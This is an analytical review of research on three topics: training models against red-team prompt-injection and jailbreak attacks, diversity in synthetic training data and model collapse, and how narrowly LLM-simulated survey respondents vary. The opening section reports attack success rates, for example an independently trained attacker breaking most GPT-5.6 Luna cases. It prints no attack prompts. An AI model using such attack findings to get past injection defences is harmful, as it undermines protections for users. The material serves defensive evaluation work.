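Developers often train a model to resist the attacks that red-teaming finds. If those attacks are too similar, the model may learn to recognise them without learning to resist others. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in a pilot experiment in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, before building their own defence, RETA. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a set of standard attacks plus new ones from an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to succeed. The new attacks concentrated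 on two templates.

Success on one unseen family of attacks rose after training, but the paper's averages improved.

| Measure | Undefended | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, one unseen family | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| Attack success, average of five families | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Attack success, adaptive search | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| User's task completed under attack | 44.5% | 40.8% |
| User's task completed without an attack | 61.9% | 49.5% |

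Given the averages, it is hard to claim that narrow training made the model less secure overall. Attacks from the unseen family succeeded about 21 more times in 420 cases, which is suggestive but not conclusive for a single training run. The greatest harm was to ordinary usefulness, since the trained model completed far fewer tasks even when it was not under attack.

The average over five families may also overstate how broadly the training protects the model. The paper describes all five as held out, but two of them are the templates on which the generated attacks had concentrated. Attacks from each family succeeded against the undefended model between 25.2% and 46.2% of the time, so a steep fall in those two alone could explain the whole improvement. The adaptive search avoids this problem because it looks for new attacks against the trained model. Its success also fell, from 23 to 16 of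 40 cases, so the training probably gave some protection beyond the two templates.

The pilot compares the trained model with an undefended one, so it can't separate the effect of narrow attacks from the effect of fine-tuning in general. A later experiment in the same paper tests variety more directly. The researchers divided the attacker's training into five phases and trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase. When the attacker wasn't rewarded for new strategies, the success rate of attacks from another unseen family rose from 20% against the first defender to 25% against the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. The trends favour variety, but the best defender in each series did equally well, and the final defenders of the two series differed by only five points.

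Narrow attacks were only part of the pilot model's problem. When He, Wang and colleagues also taught the model to reason about whether its next action served the user's task, average attack success over the five families fell from 19.6% to 4.2%, and success for the adaptive search fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. Teaching a model to respond differently to attacks may therefore help as much as changing the attacks it trains on.

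A second case comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues' AdvGRPO experiments, where the attackers converged on a few approaches. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter defender alongside a 14-billion-parameter attacker, then tested the defender on four benchmarks of harmful requests. Some of these contain jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The table compares attack success against this defender with published results for AdvGame, which also trains an attacker and a defender together.

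| Benchmark | Untrained defender | AdvGRPO | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 24.0% | 10.3% |

The defender improved on every benchmark, but it matched AdvGame only on the first two. It improved least on DAN, a set of jailbreaks unlike those in its training. Attack success fell by 39% on DAN, compared with 75% on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that narrow attacks may explain this weakness, but they did not test this by training a defender on more varied attacks.

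Training against a weaker attacker, with 7 billion parameters, produced a weaker defender, with attack success rates of 31.7% on WildJailbreak and 25.7% on DAN. AdvGame got better results with an attacker of the same size, so attacker strength can't explain its lead. But AdvGame also uses a different training algorithm, and there is no measure of how varied its attacks were, so the comparison can't show that variety caused the improvement.

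### What GPT-5.6's results show

The strongest evidence that a trained attacker can make a model more robust comes from GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on attacks from GPT-Red. Some of the tests that Wallace and colleagues ran on it used direct prompt injections, which arrive in a message to the model rather than in material it reads while working.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeed against Sol, the flagship version |
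| One hard class of direct injections | Resists 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Strong attacks, tasks and a whole domain kept out of training | Resists more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| New red-teaming exercise with GPT-Red as the attacker | Fewer than 4% succeed |
| Replay of attacks that people wrote for a 2025 competition | Resists 100%, after correction of one grading error |

These are large gains, and OpenAI found no loss of general capability. In the held-out tests, the gains also carried over to unfamiliar tasks, though not completely. The training used the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, and the evaluation used the stronger half.

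But an unfamiliar task is different from an unfamiliar kind of attack. GPT-Red supplied the attacks for most of these tests, so any method it never produces would be missing from both the training and those tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't. They also gave GPT-Red less training on images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks.

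The human attacks are the clearest independent test in the table, but people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adapt them to it. They may also have been fairly weak, since human attackers succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 13% of cases in the same type of scenario, compared with 84% for GPT-Red. A perfect score on old attacks is therefore little evidence of how the new model would hold up against a skilled person who could try repeatedly.

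Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, tested GPT-5.6 with an attacker from outside OpenAI. They trained the attacker, a small Qwen model, against a sequence of increasingly robust targets, so that it succeeded often enough at each stage to learn. Within ten attempts, it broke 93.8% of cases on GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0% on GPT-5.6 Terra. Attackers trained with two earlier methods scored 0% on both. With no further training, the new attacker also broke 47.3% of cases on the later GPT-6 Luna.

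These results don't directly contradict OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Terra is a lower-cost model than Sol, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest of the three. Yin and colleagues tested the models at a medium reasoning level, whereas OpenAI used a roughly high one. The scenarios also differed, and ten attempts give an attacker more chances than one. On a single attempt, attacks succeeded 69.6% of the time against Luna and 18.3% against Terra.

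Even so, strong resistance to GPT-Red is not evidence of equal resistance to an independently trained attacker. Nobody has classified the two attackers' successes with the same taxonomy, so the outside test doesn't show whether the new attacks were of a different kind. The new attacker may have used familiar techniques in a way that GPT-5.6 had not learned to resist.

### When a narrow attacker is still useful

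A narrow attacker can still show that a model is not yet safe to release, because one reliable attack is enough. When Damianakis and Psounis ran the attacker trained by Yin and colleagues against Qwen3.6-35B, more than 99% of its successes shared one technique. It still broke 84.1% of the scenarios, about twice as many as their broad search did with the same amount of compute.

A varied set of attacks can also mislead if the attacks are weak. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, the benchmark's standard attack and the untrained attacker never succeeded against GPT-6 Luna. A developer could have added many more attacks of that quality and still concluded that the model was secure. The worst-case argument assumes a best effort for each kind of attack, so a broad test needs strong attacks of each kind.

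A narrow attacker can also be a starting point for attacking a new target. The attacker trained against Terra broke 35.5% of cases on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 within ten attempts, and further training against Muse Spark raised this to 82.3%. A fixed, narrow set of attacks also helps a developer check a repair, because the developer can run the same attacks before and after the change. The result applies only to the weakness the developer meant to fix, so a claim of general robustness needs other attacks.

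Varied attacks plausibly train a better defence than narrow ones, but the case is incomplete. Training on narrow attacks probably gives some protection against other kinds, as the adaptive search in the RETA pilot suggests, and a model may learn more from a strong narrow attacker than from a weak varied one. A direct test would train one copy of a model on narrow attacks and another on the same number of equally strong varied attacks, then attack both copies with techniques absent from both training sets. Damianakis and Psounis released a varied set of successful attacks that could be used in this test, but they have not yet trained a defender on it.

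## What does low diversity do to synthetic training data?

Low diversity makes a synthetic dataset less useful than its size suggests. When researchers kept the generator and the number of examples the same but started from more varied material, models trained on the data performed better. The variety has to be in the content, because prompts that change only the names and settings in a problem can raise a diversity score without improving the trained model much.

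### How developers make synthetic data

A developer usually starts with a few real examples or a list of topics. The developer includes these in a prompt for a model to write something new, and software repeats the request thousands of times. For reasoning tasks, a model also writes a solution to each new problem. Filters then discard examples that are badly formatted or whose answer changes from one attempt to the next. The remaining examples become training data for another model, often a smaller one. The model that generates the examples is normally post-trained, so its tendencies end up in the data.

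Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, use a standard approximation that helps to explain why near-duplicates teach so little. Training on an example z moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on z. The effect on a different problem z′ is roughly

reduction in loss on z′ ∝ ∇loss(z) · ∇loss(z′)

The dot product is large when both gradients point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. If ten thousand problems about shop discounts all have nearly the same gradient, training on any of them barely helps the model with a test problem that needs a different skill.

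The benefit for discount problems also runs out, and by the ten-thousandth near-duplicate the model has hardly anything left to learn. Each training step raises a correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that token. The increase at p = 99% is therefore one-fiftieth of the increase at p = 50%.

### Does varied data train better models?

Chen and colleagues tested how the diversity of synthetic data affects pretraining. They extracted 620,000 topics from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write passages about them, and mixed the passages with 34 billion tokens of real text, code and mathematics. Their diversity score groups ten texts into clusters and divides the number of clusters by the number of texts per cluster, so two clusters of five score 0.4 and five clusters of two score 2.5. In models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters, a higher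 score was associated with higher average accuracy on eight benchmarks. The larger model benefited more, and the benefit was clearest after supervised fine-tuning.

This main result is only a correlation, because the researchers' choices of topics, prompts and generators each changed more than diversity. In one experiment, 100,000 topics with ten passages each gave 0.58 billion tokens, while 300,000 topics with 30 passages each gave 4.43 billion. The researchers trained on 4.5 billion tokens from every set, so the model saw the smallest set nearly eight times and the largest about once.

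In the same experiment, diversity and accuracy first increased and then levelled off or fell as the number of passages per topic rose from 10 to 30. Adding passages reduced exact repetition, so accuracy should have kept rising if repetition were the only problem. The extra passages were probably too similar to one another to add much.

Jung and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly. They used one pipeline to generate a pool of 1.5 million mathematics problems with solutions, then drew subsets of 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 with different levels of diversity. They did the same for natural language inference and trained more than 300 models in all. Their measure of diversity, G-Vendi, is the Vendi Score computed on the gradients each example produces in a small model, so two problems count as similar if training on them would change that model in similar ways.

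For datasets of 100,000 mathematics examples, G-Vendi had a rank correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 0.75 for the Vendi Score on ordinary text embeddings and 0.74 for the entropy of two-word sequences. A varied set of 10,000 examples often beat a less varied set of 100,000. On test problems similar to the original seeds, however, dataset size mattered more, and extra diversity stopped helping above a fairly low level.

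These are still correlations, although size and pipeline can't explain them. A more varied subset may also contain harder problems, or more problems of the kinds the benchmarks use.

The clearest experimental evidence comes from *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026). They had GPT-4.1 rewrite school arithmetic problems from GSM8K to build seven datasets of about 7,400 problems each. The least diverse dataset had 999 variants of each of about seven original problems, and the most diverse had nine variants of each of about 740. GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions for all seven datasets, so the teacher model stayed the same.

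A 1-billion-parameter Llama model became more accurate as the number of seeds increased. Across the seven datasets, accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with a measure of how fully the problems covered a reference set, but no significant correlation with how closely individual problems resembled that set. A 3-billion-parameter model did well even with few seeds, so the harm from narrow data depends partly on the student model's existing abilities.

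More seeds also mean more human-written material, which is one reason the experiment is realistic. But this means the result supports variety taken from real problems. Asking a generator to be more creative with the same seven problems might not provide the same benefit.

### BARE: base models draft, instruct models refine

Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025), in *BARE*, looked to base models for more varied data. They gave three examples to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B and had each write 1,000 school mathematics problems. The average embedding similarity between problems was 0.313 for the base model and 0.421 for the instruct model. The instruct model's problems were more alike even though it was sampled at a higher temperature (1.0, against 0.7 for the base model), which usually increases variety.

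However, a base model's drafts are often bad. The model may misread its own question or get the arithmetic wrong. To measure quality, the researchers mixed one generated problem with three real ones and asked GPT-4o to find the poor one. A judge guessing at random would miss it 75% of the time. GPT-4o missed the instruct model's problems 51% of the time, the base model's 44%, and the smaller 8B base model's only 23%.

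BARE, short for Base-Refine, therefore has two steps. A base model writes each draft from the three examples, and an instruct model then edits each draft separately, correcting errors and ambiguities while keeping its theme. The instruct model has no access to the other drafts, so it can't edit one draft to match another. The average similarity barely changed, from 0.313 before editing to 0.305 after.

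Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 1,000 problems from each method and tested it on 500 GSM8K problems. Without the fine-tuning, the model solved 21.8% of them.

| Who wrote the draft | No refinement | Refined by Llama 70B Instruct | Refined by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B Instruct | 17.8% or 22.4% | 25.4% | 30.8% |
| Llama 70B base | 22.4% | 29.8% | 35.8% |

The BARE paper gives two figures for the unrefined instruct data, 17.8% and 22.4%. Its best-known claim, a 101% improvement, compares BARE's 35.8% with the lower figure. Compared with the higher figure, the improvement is 60%. The lower figure would mean that training on the instruct model's problems made the student worse, and the higher one that it made almost no difference.

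Down the columns, using a base model for the drafts added 4.4 points with the Llama editor and 5.0 with GPT-4o. These comparisons are interventions, since only the model writing the drafts changed. With 500 test problems, neither gap is conclusive by itself, but both favor the base model. Across the rows, refinement helped more than switching to a base model did. Training on unrefined base-model problems was hardly better than no training, so the students needed both variety and correct, clear examples.

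The results on other tasks are less consistent. On a test that asks models to predict the output of code, the base model's problems were more alike than the instruct model's (a similarity of 0.468, compared with 0.389), because it kept copying phrases from the three examples. A student trained on data from the 70B version of BARE scored 25.6% on this test, slightly below the 26.0% from instruct data alone. With the 8B version, the student scored 28.1%, compared with 20.6%. On medical questions, BARE with the 70B models reached 79%, compared with 73% for either model alone, but replacing the editor with GPT-4o lowered this to 63%. The medical test had only 100 questions, so some of these differences are probably noise.

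BARE also needs a base model to write the drafts, so families whose developers release only the finished assistant can't be used for that step. But a model from a different family can do the editing. When GPT-4o edited drafts from the small Llama 8B base model, the student solved 32.8% of the GSM8K problems, more than with any of the GPT-4o prompting methods in the study.

### Do seeds and personas change the content?

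Developers who can't use a base model often vary the prompt instead. They can use a list of seed problems or topics to change what each example is about, or a list of personas so that the model writes as or for a different person each time. Both methods can make a dataset look varied, but they have quite different effects on mathematics problems.

Jung and colleagues compared a dataset built from many seed problems and few personas with one built from few seeds and many personas. The same model wrote both datasets, and the researchers drew equal numbers of training examples from each. The table scales accuracy so that 100 equals the accuracy of a model trained on the study's full pool of problems. Each figure averages five runs with 10,000 examples.

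| | Many seeds, few personas | Few seeds, many personas |
|---|---|---|
| Seed problems | 10,000 | 100 |
| Personas | 100 | 10,000 |
| Vendi Score on text embeddings | 22.0 | 24.5 |
| G-Vendi | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Relative accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks | 54.8 | 38.2 |

The embedding score ranked the datasets in the wrong order. A persona can turn a problem about a farmer's apples into one about an astronaut's oxygen tanks without changing the calculation. With 50,000 examples, the gap in accuracy grew to 21 points, so more data of the same kind didn't compensate for the missing seeds.

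Zhu and colleagues saw the same thing with GPT-4o. Persona prompts lowered the average similarity of its mathematics problems from 0.427 to 0.308, slightly below the base model's, but mostly by changing the background details. Asking for several problems in one response lowered it to 0.347, and asking for a problem different from all earlier ones lowered it to 0.398. Student models trained on data from any of these methods did worse than those trained on base-model drafts edited by GPT-4o.

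Personas worked much better for Chen and colleagues, whose best pretraining data came from prompts that combined a topic with a writing style and an intended audience. The task probably explains the difference. An explanation of gravity for a child needs different content from one for an engineer, but an arithmetic problem may need the same sum whether it is about a child or an engineer. Because the prompts changed style and audience as well as topic, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of personas. Adding several topics to each prompt made the passages less diverse, perhaps because GPT-4o kept using similar combinations of topics.

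In experiments by Jung and colleagues, persona prompts gave the best results even in mathematics with fewer than about 5,000 examples, but the advantage disappeared with more. By around 100,000 examples, both persona prompts and plain prompts had stopped improving the student model.

### Rewriting real documents

A more reliable way to get varied content is to start every example from a different real document. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues developed this approach at Google DeepMind to salvage data that developers would otherwise throw away (*Generative Data Refinement*, 2025). A model rewrites each document to remove private details or abuse and changes as little else as possible.

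In their main test of diversity, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro clean up 100,000 pairs of messages from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for abusive posts. They also had it write 100,000 short conversations from scratch.

| | Original messages | Rewritten messages | Conversations from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Overlap in two-word sequences between texts | 0.0037 | 0.0038 | 0.012 |

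The rewritten messages overlapped no more than the originals. The conversations written from scratch overlapped about three times as much, were closer together in embedding space, and formed several dense clusters. The variety in the rewritten messages is clearly in their content, because it comes from what thousands of people chose to discuss. A model fine-tuned on these messages answered 92% of questions about facts in the originals, so the rewriting had kept much of the information.

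The comparison puts the synthetic conversations at a disadvantage because they came from a general prompt without a list of topics. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues also didn't train two identical models on the two datasets, so they showed that rewriting preserves variety but not how much a student model gains from it. Rewriting can take a lot of computation, in the worst case about a third as much as training on the same data. It doesn't help where real documents don't exist, and any gaps in the real documents carry over to the rewritten data.

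### Removing duplicates

Deduplication, like the similarity filters in red-teaming, doesn't make rare content easier to generate. A developer who wants 100 problems of a kind that appears once in 1,000 attempts still needs about 100,000 attempts.

Filtering also shrinks the dataset. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) tests this trade-off with a text classifier and finds that the net effect depends on whether too little variety or too few examples limits performance more. Its method helped when enough examples remained after filtering. For developers who care most about the classifier's performance, the paper suggests a similarity threshold of 0.90 instead of the default 0.85.

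A filter's measure of similarity matters at least as much as its threshold. A filter based on text embeddings may keep a hundred word problems that use the same calculation because their stories differ. Jung and colleagues propose a method that instead groups examples by gradient, generates new ones, and keeps only those that fall in sparsely filled groups. It then draws examples for the next prompts from the enlarged pool and repeats the process. Unlike ordinary deduplication, this can gradually change what the generator writes.

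With this method, the student kept improving beyond 100,000 examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a million of the resulting problems averaged 75.3% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 72.8% for a DeepSeek model of the same size whose teacher was about 20 times as large. The two models also differ in their data and training, so the 2.5-point gap doesn't measure how much diversity contributed.

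### Classifiers and safety

A classifier can't learn a category that is missing from its training data. Zhu and colleagues had models write 500 messages in the style of 20 online newsgroups and choose the group for each. The Llama 70B instruct model covered at most 14 groups, while the base model covered 19. A classifier trained on only 14 groups can't score above 70% on a test with equal numbers of messages from all 20.

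The researchers trained small classifiers on these messages and on synthetic emails labelled as spam or legitimate. F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1.

| Source of the training data | Newsgroups, accuracy | Spam, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | 26% | 0.753 |
| Llama 8B base | 41% | 0.790 |
| BARE with Llama 8B | 40% | 0.872 |
| Llama 70B Instruct | 30% | 0.848 |
| Llama 70B base | 29% | 0.819 |
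| BARE with Llama 70B | 49% | 0.771 |

BARE produced the best result on each task, but the results were otherwise inconsistent. The 70B base model's data covered more newsgroups than the instruct model's but produced a slightly worse classifier, perhaps because many of the messages didn't fit their labels. For spam, the larger version of BARE did worse than either of the models it combines. A developer building a safety classifier could reasonably expect it to miss cases that its synthetic training data leaves out, but a more diverse dataset won't necessarily produce a better classifier.

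The evidence is mixed on how low diversity in training data affects the safety of the trained model. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama models on ordinary questions with answers from one model, four models or people. They then gave the models harmful requests combined with jailbreaks and looked for responses that were both harmful and well written, since those are the most usable.

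Among the 8B models, 39.4% of responses met both conditions. The model trained on answers from a single small source produced 36.3% of these, compared with 25% if the four versions tested had contributed equally. In the 70B models, however, training on several sources became more dangerous as the sources grew larger. The researchers suggest that large models from different companies refuse in different ways, which may give the student model conflicting examples. A developer may want training data that varies in subject matter but not in when to refuse. None of the training described here was safety training as such, and the case for variety is similarly incomplete for adversarial training on red-team attacks.

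### Model collapse and the replies to it

All the experiments so far involve a single round, in which one model generates data and another trains on it. If the second model then generates data for a third, losses can build up. Shumailov and colleagues made this widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they showed that training indiscriminately on generated text causes irreversible defects, as rare events disappear and the model's behaviour narrows.

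Synthetic training data can lose rare kinds of text by chance alone. If a kind of text makes up 0.1% of a model's output, about 37% of random samples of 1,000 texts will contain none of it. A new model trained only on one of those samples has no examples of that kind of text to learn from, and neither does a successor trained only on the new model's output.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of this for data from a Gaussian distribution. When each generation's output completely replaces the data before it, the expected distance from the original distribution after T generations is at least

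1 − exp( −T² · d / (128π · n) )

where d is the effective dimension of the data and n is the smallest sample size. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 1% after 20 generations and 63% after 200. Collapse is certain in the end, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will be quick. Real losses can of course be faster than a lower bound.

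The main reply is that developers keep their human data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable with synthetic data alone, but that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. According to *The Deterministic Horizon*, even 1% real data qualitatively changes the outcome.

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, measured the effect of mixing synthetic and human text over 20 generations. In each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh base model on 4,000 texts from a growing pool, then added its output and new human posts to the pool. With tweets as the human data, quality and diversity hardly changed when one-sixteenth of the added text was synthetic. The losses grew at one-eighth and one-quarter and levelled off from one-half upwards. Some other sources lost little at any ratio, and for Wikipedia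 text the losses were largest at intermediate ratios, so these experiments don't establish a single safe percentage.

*Context Collapse* describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop further improvement. This more pessimistic result seems to contradict the reply, but much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a training mixture can stay stable for many generations and still count as collapsed, because using more human text would have produced a better model. Someone who defines collapse as continued decline until the model is useless would call the same mixture safe.

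The theory is still unsettled. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites a November 2026 paper titled *Model collapse is avoidable even as real data vanishes*, which deals with repeated estimation of a Gaussian. There is more agreement on the practical points that replacing human data entirely is dangerous and that keeping a substantial amount of it prevents the worst outcome. It remains an open question how much performance a model loses when trained on a stable mixture of human and synthetic data, and a proof about Gaussians can't settle this for language models.

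### Would narrow generators speed up collapse?

The Gaussian argument assumes that each model's output differs from its training data only through random error. A post-trained generator also systematically produces common answers too often, so in theory rare answers should become rarer with each generation of models.

Suppose 10% of human texts are of a rare kind, and the odds of the common kind are 1.5 times as high in each model's output as in its training data. The table gives the expected share of the rare kind in the next model's training data.

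| Generation | Faithful generator | Narrow generator, synthetic data only | Narrow generator, half fresh human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 6.9% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.4% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.2% | 7.6% |

A fairly mild preference for the common kind nearly eliminates the rare one within ten generations. Fresh human data stops the decline, because the human half of the mixture always contributes five percentage points, but the rare kind's share settles about a quarter below its original level. Each side of the dispute could cite the last column, since the mixture is stable but permanently less varied than human text.

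The experiments do not quite test this prediction. Kovač and colleagues used base models fine-tuned on human and synthetic posts, with no preference training or reinforcement learning, so their loops probably left out much of the narrowing found in commercial assistants. They did examine the diversity of the human data, by running 1,600 loops on 800 groups of posts. Loops whose human data had more varied meanings tended to lose less quality, while those with more varied wording tended to lose more. For the loss of semantic diversity, the overall effect of varied meanings was close to zero, although it was positive within every individual dataset. These results come from regressions, and varied posts may differ from uniform ones in other ways.

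Schaffelder and Gatt varied the number of models that generated the training data, but for only one generation. They measured how predictable each fine-tuned model's answers were to the original Llama model, using perplexity, which is 1 for completely predictable text. For the 8B model, perplexity was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on one source, 1.38 after training on four and 2.68 after training on human answers. The answers' variety of meaning changed less than their predictability. Models trained on four sources predicted human text better than those trained on one.

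This gives some support to the idea that training on data from only a few teachers makes a student's output less diverse. But the single source was always a Llama model, and so was the student, so part of the effect may come from a model learning from its own family's output. The researchers also caution that mixing sources changes style and alignment as well as diversity. Even when trained on data from four sources, the student gave far more predictable answers than when trained on human data.

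## Do simulated survey respondents vary as people do?

Simulated respondents usually vary much less than people do. In a 2026 test of GPT-5.4, the spread of simulated answers averaged about a quarter of the human spread, although the average answers were moderately close to the human ones. A simulated survey can therefore give a rough idea of average opinion but mislead anyone who wants to know how divided people are or which opinions go together.

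### How silicon sampling works

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced silicon sampling using GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI. They simulated votes in US presidential elections in these steps:

1. Take a real participant in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a major survey of US public opinion.
2. Turn the person's race, gender, age, party, ideology and other characteristics into a short first-person description.
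3. Add an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for".
4. Record the probability that GPT-3 assigns to each candidate's name as the next words.
5. Repeat this for every participant and compare the results with the votes people reported.

The real participants are there to correct for who writes on the internet. If V is a vote and B a person's background, the overall result is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B)

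where the sum runs over all backgrounds. Without the descriptions, both terms would come from GPT-3, and its mix of backgrounds would reflect its training text. Silicon sampling takes P(B) from a representative survey and only P(V | B) from the model. The result is still wrong if the model misjudges how people of a given background vote.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Individual votes that match | Matches among independents |
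|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

GPT-3 did well in two other tests. In one, it listed words that describe Democrats and Republicans, and readers thought people had written 61.2% of its lists, compared with 61.7% of the lists that people did write. In the other, it answered a survey question after seeing a participant's answers to eleven others, and its answers were related to those eleven about as strongly as people's own answers were.

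These tests provide little evidence about variation among people with the same background. To compare predictions with individual votes, Argyle and colleagues counted any predicted probability of voting Republican above 50% as a Republican vote. If 60% of people with some background vote Republican, this rule counts all of them as Republican voters. In the eleven-question test, most of each simulated person's answers came from a real person, so the main result doesn't show whether a fully simulated person's answers would be consistent with one another.

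### Averages, spread and whole people

A simulated sample can match people in its averages, in its spread, and in how each respondent's answers relate to one another. Suppose people rate two policies from 1 to 5. Half give both policies a 1 and half give both a 5, so each policy averages 3.

If every simulated respondent gives both policies a 3, the averages are correct but there is no disagreement. The averages and the spread are both correct if half the simulated ratings of each policy are 1 and half are 5. But if each respondent's two ratings are unrelated, half of the respondents rate one policy 1 and the other 5, which nobody in the real population does.

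On a yes-or-no question, the share of respondents who agree determines the overall spread of answers, which can hide a loss of spread within groups. A model that has every simulated Democrat agree and every simulated Republican disagree may match the overall share while removing all disagreement within each party. A fair test therefore also has to measure spread within groups.

### Early results from ChatGPT

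Researchers soon moved from GPT-3 to chatbots, and the method's weaknesses became easier to see. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the background of each of 7,530 ANES participants 30 times. Each time, the model answered as that participant, rating feelings towards political parties, racial groups and others from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

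Every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human average, but that is a lenient test when people disagree a lot. The simulated ratings varied less than human ratings on some questions, especially those about racial and religious groups. Simulated partisans were also more hostile to the other party than real partisans were, which made the US look more divided between parties than it was.

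In the simulated data, relationships between variables were less reliable than averages. Bisbee and colleagues estimated how ratings depend on age, race, party and other characteristics. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48% differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of these had the opposite sign.

The same prompt also produced more moderate ratings in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model. A researcher who repeats such a survey to track public opinion could easily mistake a model update for a shift in opinion.

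### Spread in newer models

The problem persists in newer models. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporean participants in the World Values Survey, again 30 times each. They gave the model 14 characteristics of each person and asked it 27 questions about immigration and ethics. The simulated averages differed from the human ones by about 0.4 standard deviations.

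The simulated answers varied less than the human ones on every question. Their standard deviation was, on average, 24% of the human figure when the researchers asked the questions in separate blocks and 23% when they asked them all at once. The paper sometimes calls this retained variance, but variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the share of variance retained was even lower, about a tenth on average.

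The table shows some of the ethics questions, which ask people to rate how justifiable something is from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The simulated figures come from the version with separate blocks.

| Subject | Average, people | Average, simulated | Standard deviation, people | Standard deviation, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 |
| Theft | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.00 |
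| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 | 2.86 | 1.24 |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 |

In more than 60,000 simulated interviews, practically no respondent said benefits fraud could ever be justified. Some of the human variation on such questions probably comes from careless answers, which a simulation doesn't need to copy. But careless answers can't explain the missing variation on the death penalty, where people really disagree and the model reproduced only 21% of the human spread. Errors in the spread and the average don't always occur together. On homosexuality, the model reproduced 70% of the human spread, the most for any question, but its average was one of the furthest from the human figure.

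Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, studied variation within demographic groups. They divided ANES participants into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion, and asked four models for each subgroup's views on abortion and unauthorised immigrants. They used the models' answer probabilities directly, so random sampling didn't affect the results. The table gives the share of subgroups in which a single answer accounted for more than 95% of the total.

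| Source of the answers | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | not stated, but less uniform than the larger models |

The human figures are probably too high because the subgroups are small. About 6,500 participants are split into 395 subgroups, an average of about 16 people each, and a subgroup of one is always unanimous. The models' probabilities don't have this problem, so the real gap is likely to be wider than the table shows. The two smaller Llama models may also be narrower than people on abortion, even though they seem to match them here. Li and colleagues report the same overall pattern across subgroups.

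This uniformity can raise a model's accuracy score. If 60% of a group holds one opinion and 40% another, a model that always gives the majority opinion matches a randomly chosen member 60% of the time. A model that reproduces the 60/40 split matches only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A high rate of matching individual answers, like the one GPT-3 achieved on votes, is therefore no evidence that a model's answers vary as people's do.

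### Base models make more varied respondents

GPT-3 was a base model, while most later studies used post-trained models. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters by comparing three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew Research Center questions about economics. The models either answered as individual respondents in free text, which another model sorted into categories, or directly estimated the share of people who would choose each option.

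The table gives the average error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the human distribution. An equal split among the four options has an error of 0.271.

| Model | Individual answers, base | Individual answers, post-trained | Direct estimate, base | Direct estimate, post-trained |
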